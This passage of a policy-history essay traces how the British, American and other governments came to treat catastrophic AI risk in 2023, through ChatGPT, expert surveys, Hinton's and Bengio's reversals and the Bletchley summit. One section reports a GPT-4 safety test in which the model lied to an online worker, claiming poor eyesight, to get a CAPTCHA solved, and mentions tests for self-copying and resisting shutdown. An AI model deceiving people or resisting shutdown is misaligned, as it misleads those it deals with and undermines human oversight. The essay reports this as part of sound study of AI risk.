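A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a British research organisation, described a "turbulent" run-up in which critics attacked the narrow guest list and the focus on hypothetical dangers. Harris did not confirm her attendance until 26 October, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had still not confirmed hers by then, but both attended.

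The British government's list of confirmed guests, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has about 120 organisations on it. They include 27 governments besides Britain's, seven international bodies such as the United Nations, 46 academic and campaigning organisations, and 40 companies and industry bodies. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, attended, as did the Center for AI Safety. But the government also invited the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which concentrate on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. The complaint about a narrow guest list therefore fits the companies better than the campaigners.

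On 1 November, 28 governments by the British count signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Ministers conceded in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that participants had "a range of views" about which risks should come first. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended that day, writes in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that some people in the room feared extinction, others thought the dangers small, and others, including himself, saw a series of separate and manageable security problems. A government's signature is therefore good evidence that it accepted the subject as official business, but not that it believed in extinction risk.

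On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments, the European Union and ten companies supported a plan for testing frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, including the United States, France, Japan, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments agreed to develop public testing "depending on their circumstances". Neither commitment carried a legal penalty. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) also announced that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of AI science, and that South Korea and France would host further summits. The United States was founding its own safety institute alongside Britain's.

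A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, called the declaration a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and pointed out that all the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a text on AI ethics in 2021. Martin also thought the agreements were thin, but valued the deadlines that future meetings would impose on officials and companies. The UNESCO comparison is fair as far as the signatures go, but less fair to the summit as a whole, because the UNESCO text did not come with a programme for governments to test the most advanced models before release.

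### How China came to be at the summit

Britain's decision to include China was the most contested part of the preparations. In mid-July people were still publicly urging Sunak to invite it, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit in UK* (2023). In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, Clifford says the government decided "early on" that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible unless Britain at least invited China. He began his ten weeks of work on the summit in late August, so he may know of any earlier decision only from colleagues.

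The invitation to China became public on 19 September. According to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, news had emerged the week before that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the technology's leading countries. Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Martin presumes that Sunak had secured American consent.

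When Clifford and his colleagues went to Beijing, he found that they were "pushing on an open door". Staff at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, presented their own view of AI risk, which included models that could copy themselves and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, much as Western safety researchers' views did. Clifford thinks the timing helped. American export controls on chips seemed to be working in late 2023 and China felt behind, which in his view made it readier to talk. He doubted that Britain could have obtained even the declaration six months later. This is one participant's impression, but if he is right, the controls helped bring China to a summit that nobody had planned when Washington imposed them.

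Reporters disagreed about what China did on the second day. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance in favor of humanity*, reported for the Associated Press that China did not attend. The Chinese technology ministry said the next day that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had been at the ministerial meeting (The Japan Times, 2023), although Britain had left him off its list of "like-minded" participants and out of the group photograph. An official British photograph reproduced by ChinaTalk shows Wu with Donelan at Bletchley on 2 November, so he was at least at the venue. China did not join the testing plan. Clifford says the organisers had always expected a limited global agreement and a more substantial one among Western governments.

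### The weeks in which official positions moved

The British position changed between 24 May and 12 June, when Sunak acknowledged existential threats in an official text, announced a summit on AI safety and made the most extreme risks part of his case for British leadership in AI. The taskforce of 24 April was not an earlier start, because its first purpose was to build British capability.

When British ministers began to act, the public had been using ChatGPT for almost six months and GPT-4 for ten weeks. The pause letter was two months old, Hinton had been speaking out for three weeks, and Altman had asked the Senate for regulation eight days earlier. The extinction statement was not yet public, and the American companies had made no commitments to the White House. No advanced AI model had caused a catastrophe or anything close to one, so the ministers were acting on forecasts, demonstrations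 and other people's alarm.

The American change is harder to date to a single period. Harris had met the chief executives almost three weeks before Sunak did, but a meeting involves little commitment. When reporters asked the White House press secretary about the extinction statement, she spoke in general terms about reducing AI's risks to seize its opportunities. The first measurable step came in the week of 21 July, when the seven companies agreed to test their models for dangers that included help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. By then the extinction statement had been public for seven weeks and Britain had announced its summit, so, judging by the dates, many more events could have influenced Washington than London.

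On 30 October, Biden signed an order that turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties. Martin suggests that the approaching summit acted as a "forcing function" on the United States. The summit may well have affected the date, since it opened two days later, but White House officials had been working on an order since at least July and had their own reasons for wanting one. In London on 1 November, Harris said that governments should address "the full spectrum" of AI risks, including those already affecting people. Sunak was still saying that Britain should understand AI before regulating it. When the summit ended, neither Parliament nor Congress had passed a law on the development of frontier models.

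## Whether ChatGPT supplied the missing evidence

The simplest account of the neglect is that governments had seen no machine that looked capable of causing a catastrophe, and began to pay attention once they had. It depends on three claims:

- Officials act on a new technological danger when someone demonstrates the ability behind it, and seldom on forecasts.
- Before late 2022 nobody had demonstrated such an ability in AI.
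- ChatGPT, and then GPT-4, demonstrated it.

The American chip controls of October 2022 count against the claim about officials, because their designers acted on a forecast that, Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk, he "couldn't prove to anyone" in 2021. He credits Jake Sullivan with giving his group "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most people's attention. But the administration could justify the controls in public by military dangers that needed no proof. So the claim holds only in a weaker form. A few officials will act on a forecast, and they find it easier when a familiar danger justifies the same measure.

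### The evidence of 2020

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its developers can measure how far its predictions miss. A scaling law is a regular relationship between that error and the resources that go into training. For computation, a simple form is:

error = a × (computation)^−b

Here a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate by training a series of smaller models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the computation cuts the error by 10%. A hundred times the computation then leaves 81% of the original error, and a thousand times about 73%. The gains are modest, but a developer can predict them before paying for the larger model. The 2020 paper that impressed Buchanan gave specialists a reason to expect progress to continue for as long as someone would fund it.

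A minister would have found this formula hard to use. It predicts a model's error rate, but nobody could tell from that whether a model of a given size would be able to write a legal brief or a working program, let alone help someone make a weapon. GPT-3 was a more concrete demonstration in May 2020, but it reached mostly programmers and researchers, and it came in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

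Most AI researchers do not seem to have changed their forecasts either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which they gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar survey in 2022 also produced the year 2060. The samples differed, so the exact match is partly luck, but two years after GPT-3's release the average forecast of people who published in the field was not visibly shorter. It would be odd to expect ministers to have changed their minds faster.

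ChatGPT was not a great technical advance on earlier models. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman, who worked on it at OpenAI, said that its raw abilities on standard tests did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, and that it was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who also worked on it, said that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some of their colleagues doubted the product would succeed. They thought a chatbot based on a two-year-old model might seem boring, and a chatbot from Meta had flopped a few months earlier.

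The claim that nobody had demonstrated the ability before late 2022 is therefore false, though it is roughly true of demonstrations that a non-specialist could judge. With ChatGPT, a minister who previously had to decide which experts to believe could type in a question on a subject he knew and read the answer. The surprise inside OpenAI suggests that the people most familiar with the evidence were poor judges of what would convince everyone else.

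Governments routinely act on evidence that ministers cannot interpret themselves, such as epidemiological models, because they employ people who can. If the evidence existed in 2020 and few officials noticed, that was partly because governments had so few people who could interpret it.

### The British white paper

Britain is the best test of whether a visible demonstration was enough to make governments act. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the UK government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). In it, ministers declined to take specific action on foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of data and adapted to many tasks, on the grounds that doing so would risk "stifling innovation".

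One reply is that civil servants had written most of the white paper before ChatGPT existed, and the document's history supports this for its main framework. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Boris Johnson's government promised a white paper in 2021 and set out the approach in July 2022. Liz Truss's 49-day government inherited the project, followed by Rishi Sunak's. The call for views on the July proposals drew more than 130 responses and closed on 26 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment of the white paper, calls its approach the "proposed continuation of a sector-led approach". Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, complained that a "long gestation period" had produced a minimal proposal.

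The passage about foundation models is newer. The law firm Shoosmiths pointed out that ministers addressed generative AI directly in the white paper, which they had not done in July 2022. The footnotes include articles from 2023 on whether ChatGPT was a cybersecurity threat and on criminals who had started to use it. The text also mentions a commitment from the Budget of 15 March, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, so civil servants were still editing the document when GPT-4 came out. This does not show that ministers had weighed GPT-4, because adding a line about the Budget is much easier than reopening a position that several ministries have agreed. But ministers certainly knew about ChatGPT, considered what it meant for regulation, and decided to wait.

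Slow government machinery also does not fully explain that decision, because ministers announced the taskforce to build British AI capability in the same four months. Their first response to ChatGPT was to want more of the technology. This was reasonable given what they had seen, because evidence that a machine is capable gives a government as much reason to invest in it as to fear it.

"A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", the British white paper of 29 March, also addressed catastrophe. It proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and threats to biosecurity. It also suggested that the law might require developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and President Biden imposed a duty of this kind in October. The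 British government can have learned little more about the danger between the white paper and the Downing Street statement of 24 May, but it had come to attach more importance to it.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded to the public consultation on the white paper. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* remarked that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March" and listed heightened concern about society-wide risks as one of the major developments. GPT-4 had been available throughout that period, so growing familiarity with it might explain some of the concern. Capability was still not enough to produce binding rules. In February 2024, the government, which by then had its own safety institute, accepted that every country would "in time" want mandatory requirements for the most capable models, but kept its existing approach.

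### What officials saw when they tried it

A chatbot that writes well is not in itself evidence that AI could kill large numbers of people. In the United States, the connection between ChatGPT and concern about catastrophic risk was indirect. In early April 2023, aides showed Biden ChatGPT turning a legal dispute between Delaware and New Jersey into a Bruce Springsteen song, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, recalled in an interview summarised by Quartz that they also had it explain the case as if to a first grader and draft a Supreme Court brief. The meeting also dealt with cybersecurity and jobs, and by then AI had been a priority in the West Wing for weeks.

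Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". His examples included fake pictures of the president and his dog, and bad poetry. Fake images are a good reason to worry about fraud and elections, but they have little to do with engineered diseases or a loss of control over AI. The demonstrations help explain why the president gave AI so much of his time, but they explain less well why his order covered the most extreme dangers.

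Better evidence on those dangers was available. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also published an account of its safety testing. It had let the Alignment Research Center, a small American non-profit, test whether early versions of the model could copy themselves, acquire resources and resist being shut down. The testers found them ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, however, the model asked a worker on an online jobs site to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

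The model failed the tests that mattered most, so the overall result should have reassured anyone who acts only on demonstrated ability. Its false answer to the worker was alarming mainly as a sign of what a more capable successor might do, which is again a forecast. Biden's aides and the people who described the Downing Street meeting to TIME recalled songs, fake images, and a declaration that three chief executives had signed, rather than the safety tests. If the tests influenced ministers, they probably did so through experts who had read the results.

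### Expert forecasts before and after

ChatGPT may have mattered most as evidence about how soon AGI would arrive. A machine that could discuss almost any subject made AGI seem closer, and a danger that seems closer deserves attention sooner even if nobody thinks it has become greater. The best available check is a pair of surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the first about three months before ChatGPT's release and the second in the autumn of 2023, with 2,778 participants. Both asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

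| Forecast by AI researchers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 |
| Median probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of the same outcome through people's inability to control AI | 10% | 10% |
| Share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 48% | 38% |

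The date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved thirteen years closer in a little over a year, having moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. Their estimates of danger stayed level or fell slightly, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose only a little, to 70%. Worry and timelines had also failed to move together before ChatGPT. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome rose from 2% in the 2019 survey to 5% by 2022, while the average date for human-level AI stood still.

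The survey has several weaknesses. Only 15% of the researchers contacted replied. Grace and colleagues had widened the sample from two publication venues to six, although they found no notable effect on opinion. Answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a fixed year put it 34 years away. Both figures are shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022, so the medians could miss a modest change.

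The survey also cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the other events of 2023, since researchers answered it after GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. If the two public warnings had persuaded many of them that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, their estimates of danger should have risen. Researchers may have learned little from the warnings, while ministers learned a great deal.

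Forecasts for particular abilities moved much less than the forecast for AI as a whole. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers seem to have revised their general impression of the field more than their view of what machines would do next. A vivid demonstration could be expected to have that effect, and politicians, who had no list of tasks in mind, were probably at least as easily influenced by one.

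Shorter forecasts would matter most to a government that had been waiting because AGI was far away. White House officials had waited for that reason in 2016, although the survey they cited gave a 50% chance of AGI within only 24 years. In 2023, researchers also gave a 50% chance within 24 years, for a somewhat more demanding milestone. Anyone who still accepted the 2016 reasoning could have read the new survey and kept waiting. The date by which researchers saw a 10% chance was a better reason for alarm, but it had been only seven years away in 2022, when governments showed little interest. The change in average expert opinion was therefore not enough by itself to overturn the official case for delay. The ministers who changed course had either become less willing to wait at similar odds or were listening to particular researchers whose forecasts were much shorter than average.

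## Whether the warnings of leading researchers changed minds

In 2016, White House officials advised waiting, partly because experts told them human-level AI was at least decades away. Other governments may have reasoned the same way. If so, they neglected catastrophic AI risk because mainstream AI researchers called it remote, and the neglect should have ended once leading researchers changed their minds. Earlier warnings from Hawking and Bostrom would have made little difference, because neither man built AI systems.

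This explanation depends on defections, meaning public changes of position by people whose authority had supported the old view. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was not a defector, because he had been raising the alarm for years. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he was one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in the field. Russell would probably have warned governments in 2023 even if ChatGPT had not appeared, so they could learn little about the new models from his warning. They could learn more from a researcher who became alarmed after decades of calm.

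### Two reversals

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had as much authority as anyone in the field. Their work on neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, won them the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They shared it with Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta.

At the Royal Society in London in 2015, Hinton said that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When The New Yorker's reporter asked whether people could control it, he replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, with a baby and its mother as the exception. He gave almost the same example to Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*. He had therefore doubted for at least eight years that people could control such machines. An official who took comfort from him in 2015 was relying on his forecast of when they would arrive, which was the part of his view that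 had changed most by 2023.

Geoffrey Hinton told Lazarus that PaLM, a Google language model, had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny, which he had long told people would take many years. He also concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, because thousands of copies of a program can share whatever one of them learns, while people pass on knowledge slowly. He had expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, but by May 2023 he thought it might take five to 20. He admitted that he had "kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence.

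Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google made his change of mind widely known, but he had already warned about AI in public. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he told CBS News in March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. His reasons for leaving included his age and the self-censorship that comes with working for any organisation. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, which he said he could not do while the company paid him (Fortune, 2023).

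Bengio more clearly changed sides, because he had publicly played down the danger. In Knight's (2016) interview with him, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, he said that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress and that machines were "still so stupid". He worried more about misuse, such as manipulative advertising and bad military uses, than about computers taking over.

Bengio's views then changed gradually. In January 2017 he signed the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI, one of which called for highly autonomous systems whose goals match human values. When Conn (2017) asked him why in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, he answered that researchers "have some authority that we should be using". Two years later he read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level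 AI was decades to centuries away. Bengio describes how that changed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. In GPT-4 he saw progress on deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to give to AI. He thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computation and data. He had also been working for more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He shortened his forecast for human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes him as saying that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier.

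Bengio read Russell's argument in 2019, when there was no impressive model to go with it, and did not change his research plans. In 2023, when he could use GPT-4, he came to accept much the same argument. This comparison is close to an experiment. It partly answers whether researchers could have persuaded ministers in 2019 by saying what they said in 2023, because Bengio, at least, did not yet believe it.

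### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter on 22 March. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new regulators, liability for harm, and official tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power.

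The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) reports 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Prominent signatories include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield and three research scientists at DeepMind. Early on, people added false names after someone shared the letter before its planned release. Hinton is not listed among the prominent signatories, and he told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause because China would not stop.

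Some signatories agreed with him about that. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, told AIM for its article *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the six months were meant to make the discussion concrete. He and another signatory, the Oxford machine-learning professor Michael Osborne, thought the letter had helped make the risks of AI a subject of political debate. Both had an interest in thinking so, and neither named a government decision the letter had caused.

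The Center for AI Safety kept its statement of 30 May to a single sentence, as David Krueger, then a researcher at Cambridge, had suggested. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted a text short enough to unite experts who disagreed about the details, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, a summary of a New York Times report. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders of Meta did.

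No government adopted the pause that the March letter called for. Politicians could endorse the May statement without promising anything, whereas endorsing the letter required them to say whether companies should stop training their next models. This made the statement easier to quote, but it also makes an official's approval of the statement weak evidence that they changed any policy because of it.

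### Researchers who did not move

LeCun publicly disagreed with his fellow laureates. In reply to the extinction statement, he said it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe when nobody had a design for a system as clever as a dog. Bengio had once held a similar view, assuming that human-level AI would be so unlike existing systems that researchers could hardly design safeguards for it yet. He gave up this assumption when language models improved, but LeCun did not regard those models as a path to human-level intelligence. They disagreed about what the new models meant at least as much as about what an uncontrollable machine would do.

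Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, objected on other grounds. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper she co-wrote, describes harms from large language models, such as biased output. The pause letter's organisers cited it, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as evidence of "profound risks to society and humanity". Gebru and her co-authors rejected this use because they thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing to people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made a related complaint. They also doubted that governments could contain language models as they had human cloning, one of the precedents in the letter, because the models are much easier to build.

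These critics were not defending the official policy of waiting. Gebru wanted governments to restrain AI companies because of harms people were already suffering. Critics still say Bengio neglects such harms. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports one observer's objection that he talked about future deception by AI without mentioning how fake videos already affect public debate.

Surveys by Grace and colleagues found that expert opinion about the danger hardly changed in the wider field. Hinton was reluctant to give Lazarus a number, then said that with two possibilities and very little understanding "you should say 50 per cent". That is a rule of thumb for when one knows very little, rather than an estimate. Even so, he was far more worried than the typical researcher.

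If ministers were deferring to expertise in 2023, they were deferring to a few famous people, two of whom had just changed their minds, and giving less weight to LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with those two and had not changed his. Ministers may reasonably give extra weight to a reversal, because it is hard for a scientist to make. Bengio described how painful it was to question the value of his own work. In his October 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he suggested that commercial interests and this psychological difficulty might help explain the split among researchers. But commercial interests could have influenced either side, because employees of AI companies also signed the statement.

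### Three uses for an expert

An expert can change an official's mind, make it safe for the official to voice a belief they had not dared to express, or supply a quotation for a decision the official has already made. The public record often looks the same in all three cases, since the official cites a scientist and then acts. The cases differ in what the official thought beforehand.

Some people clearly cited the letters to support positions they already held. UNESCO used the pause letter to urge governments to move faster on its AI ethics principles, which the Future of Life Institute counted as a success, but those principles dated from 2021. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a British parliamentary debate on data protection to argue that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. He had already spent years pressing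 for legal duties on social media companies.

The researchers' warnings also did not introduce British officials to the idea of catastrophic risk. Officials had probably settled the white paper's passages on existential risk and on reporting large training runs before the pause letter appeared, and Hinton left Google more than a month after the letter. The reporting idea resembles the tracking that the letter's signatories wanted, but the timing suggests that both groups drew on ideas already in circulation.

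Sunak gave extreme risks far more weight in June than the white paper had in March. The defectors and the company heads may have persuaded him that the risk was more likely than his officials had thought, or they may have made it easier for him to say something he already suspected. His public statements are consistent with both explanations. His request for early access to the companies' models is some evidence that he was doing more than repeating their warnings.

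Appointing an expert is stronger evidence of influence than quoting one, because it gives the expert a say in later decisions. In June the British government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed the pause letter and had recently written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". In November Sunak put Bengio in charge of the international scientific report. Officials who wanted only a respectable name could have quoted the two men without appointing them. But they may have chosen Hogarth and Bengio because they already agreed with them.

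The evidence from the United States is weaker. Two days after the extinction statement, Biden warned that AI could "overtake human thinking" and attributed the worry to scientists he had met in the Oval Office. Bengio also testified to the Senate in July. But the White House and Congress were both working on AI before the statement appeared.

### The same models, seen by everyone

Hinton and Bengio said that AI models had led them to change their minds, and ministers had been able to try ChatGPT for months. The researchers may therefore have been only the most visible people to react to models that would have alarmed governments anyway.

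Hinton and Bengio had more to go on than ministers did. Hinton had tried PaLM while working at Google, and his argument about digital minds sharing knowledge came from decades of work on learning. Bengio compared GPT-4 with his own unfinished research. The researchers' surprise was itself evidence, because a minister could not tell from a fluent reply that experts had expected this ability to take much longer, or that OpenAI had probably achieved it mostly by using more computation.

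Expert opinion also began to change before ChatGPT. About six years after the 2016 interview, Krueger commented on an online discussion of it, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks*, that GPT-3 had helped change researchers' views somewhat. That shift was too small to make famous researchers switch sides, and governments did not react to it.

The order of events in Britain is the best evidence that the warnings had an effect of their own. In the seven weeks between the taskforce's launch and Sunak's speech of 12 June, OpenAI released no stronger model, but Hinton resigned, Altman testified and the extinction statement came out on 30 May. However, officials may have needed that long to think through what they had already seen. If the warnings did make the difference, the dates don't separate the scientists' influence from that of the company heads, because both groups were speaking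 in the same weeks and both signed the extinction statement.

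## How extinction became a respectable word in official speech

Officials may have worried about catastrophic AI risk for years without admitting it, because a minister who talks about machines wiping out humanity can sound like a science fiction fan. If so, public language should have changed quickly once someone with a serious reputation had spoken of extinction, since officials didn't need to change their minds. Records from before 2023 should also contain traces of private concern.

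Evidence that officials were privately worried before 2023 would be a stronger sign that they had been hiding their concern than their quick change of language is. Officials whom the scientists had only just persuaded would also have started talking quickly, but they would have had no earlier concern to hide.

### Laughter in the briefing room

On 30 March 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about AI. He first asked whether the government would regulate it, saying that a thousand very clever people were warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase from the pause letter. She gave an ordinary answer about principles the administration had published the previous October and a "comprehensive process" already under way. The transcript is in the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents.

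He then quoted an expert from MIRI, the research group that had followed the White House's work in 2016, who predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good, and the room laughed, as did she. He said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She replied that the administration was taking the subject very seriously, mentioned the process again, and thanked him "for the drama".

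The laughter is fairly direct evidence of ridicule. The same reporter raised the same subject twice within minutes, and people laughed only when he mentioned everyone dying. However, he was trying to get a laugh, and his second question cited one researcher, while his first had cited a thousand signatories. The audience may have found the source as funny as the claim.

Nine weeks later, on 1 June, Biden told new graduates at the Air Force Academy's ceremony about a warning he had heard from scientists in the Oval Office. There were eight scientists, according to the Washington Examiner (2023), and Biden said some were "very worried". He did not go as far as the extinction statement, but he raised the idea of machines outthinking people.

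### From the end of a list to the middle of a speech

The British government's white paper of March had mentioned existential risk. Its joint statement of 24 May did too, at the end of a list, but this time the heads of three leading AI developers shared responsibility for the wording. It is hard to accuse a prime minister of fantasy for discussing a danger that the companies developing AI take seriously.

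On 12 June, thirteen days after the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at a press briefing mainly about hate speech and false information online that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). The statement's signatories had called for reducing the risk to be a priority alongside nuclear war, which is a claim about how much attention the danger deserves and leaves open how likely it is. Guterres's wording compared the dangers themselves, and Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, then presented the comparison as his own warning.

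Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war helped make extinction a respectable subject. Governments already had budgets, experts and treaties for both, and COVID-19 was a recent memory, so officials could treat AI as another risk of a familiar kind. The comparison also suggested a remedy. Guterres said he would favour an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he admired for its expertise and limited regulatory powers, though only member states could create one.

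Guterres spoke more freely when he answered questions. He worried that AI could remove human agency and become "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He also insisted that future catastrophes must not distract people from the damage digital platforms were already doing. This insistence probably protected him from mockery, and it answered critics such as Timnit Gebru.

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen read the whole extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Six years earlier, members of that Parliament had removed a mention of "the survival of the species" from their own resolution on robots. Von der Leyen called the threats "very real" before quoting the statement and said afterwards that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, but she did not say how likely extinction was.

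Rishi Sunak was much more careful about probability. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, he began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and fraud before turning to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity might lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement in full, then said that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over this risk right now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that an unlikely event with terrible consequences still deserves a government's attention, especially when "so many of the biggest developers" of AI are warning about it.

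In 2016, White House officials accepted much the same premise about preparing for unlikely disasters but still advised waiting, whereas Sunak used it to justify a safety institute. Because this reasoning was already available, it cannot explain the change by itself. In 2023, Sunak could also name the people who were worried.

Each of these leaders attributed the worst prospect to somebody else. A politician who quotes eminent people can truthfully report what they said without being answerable for whether it will happen. The pattern fits the ridicule explanation well, but a politician who sincerely believed the warnings would talk the same way, since few politicians can assess the science themselves.

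Sunak still drew criticism for talking about these risks. Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023), in the British magazine *The Spectator*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the Prime Minister. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported more serious criticism from experts, who thought he was still paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes. Sunak must have expected some of this, because he told his audience that the "easy speech", and the one he really wanted to give, would have been about AI's opportunities.

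### "Frontier AI" and the Bletchley Declaration

Sunak used the term "super intelligence" once on 26 October, saying AI was "sometimes referred to as" that. The summit a week later was about "frontier AI". The summit's agreement, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, along with some specialised systems that could cause harm.

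A sceptical minister can answer a warning about superintelligence by saying that no such machine exists or that it is decades away. That reply doesn't work for frontier AI, which is defined by comparison with other AI models, so some always exists, and companies were already building the next models. Officials could therefore discuss a loss of control without first agreeing on when, or whether, machines would become more intelligent than humans. But the term is vague enough to cover both a model that helps a criminal write malicious software and a future system that resists being switched off, so two governments could sign the same sentence, each with a different one in mind.

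Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the Bletchley Declaration. Its strongest phrase, "serious, even catastrophic, harm", occurs once. An earlier draft, dated 16 October and sent by British officials to the participants, was blunter in places. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on it for Bloomberg in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
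|---|---|---|
| Source of catastrophic harm | the models' "most dangerous capabilities" | their "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| What developers are building | "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |

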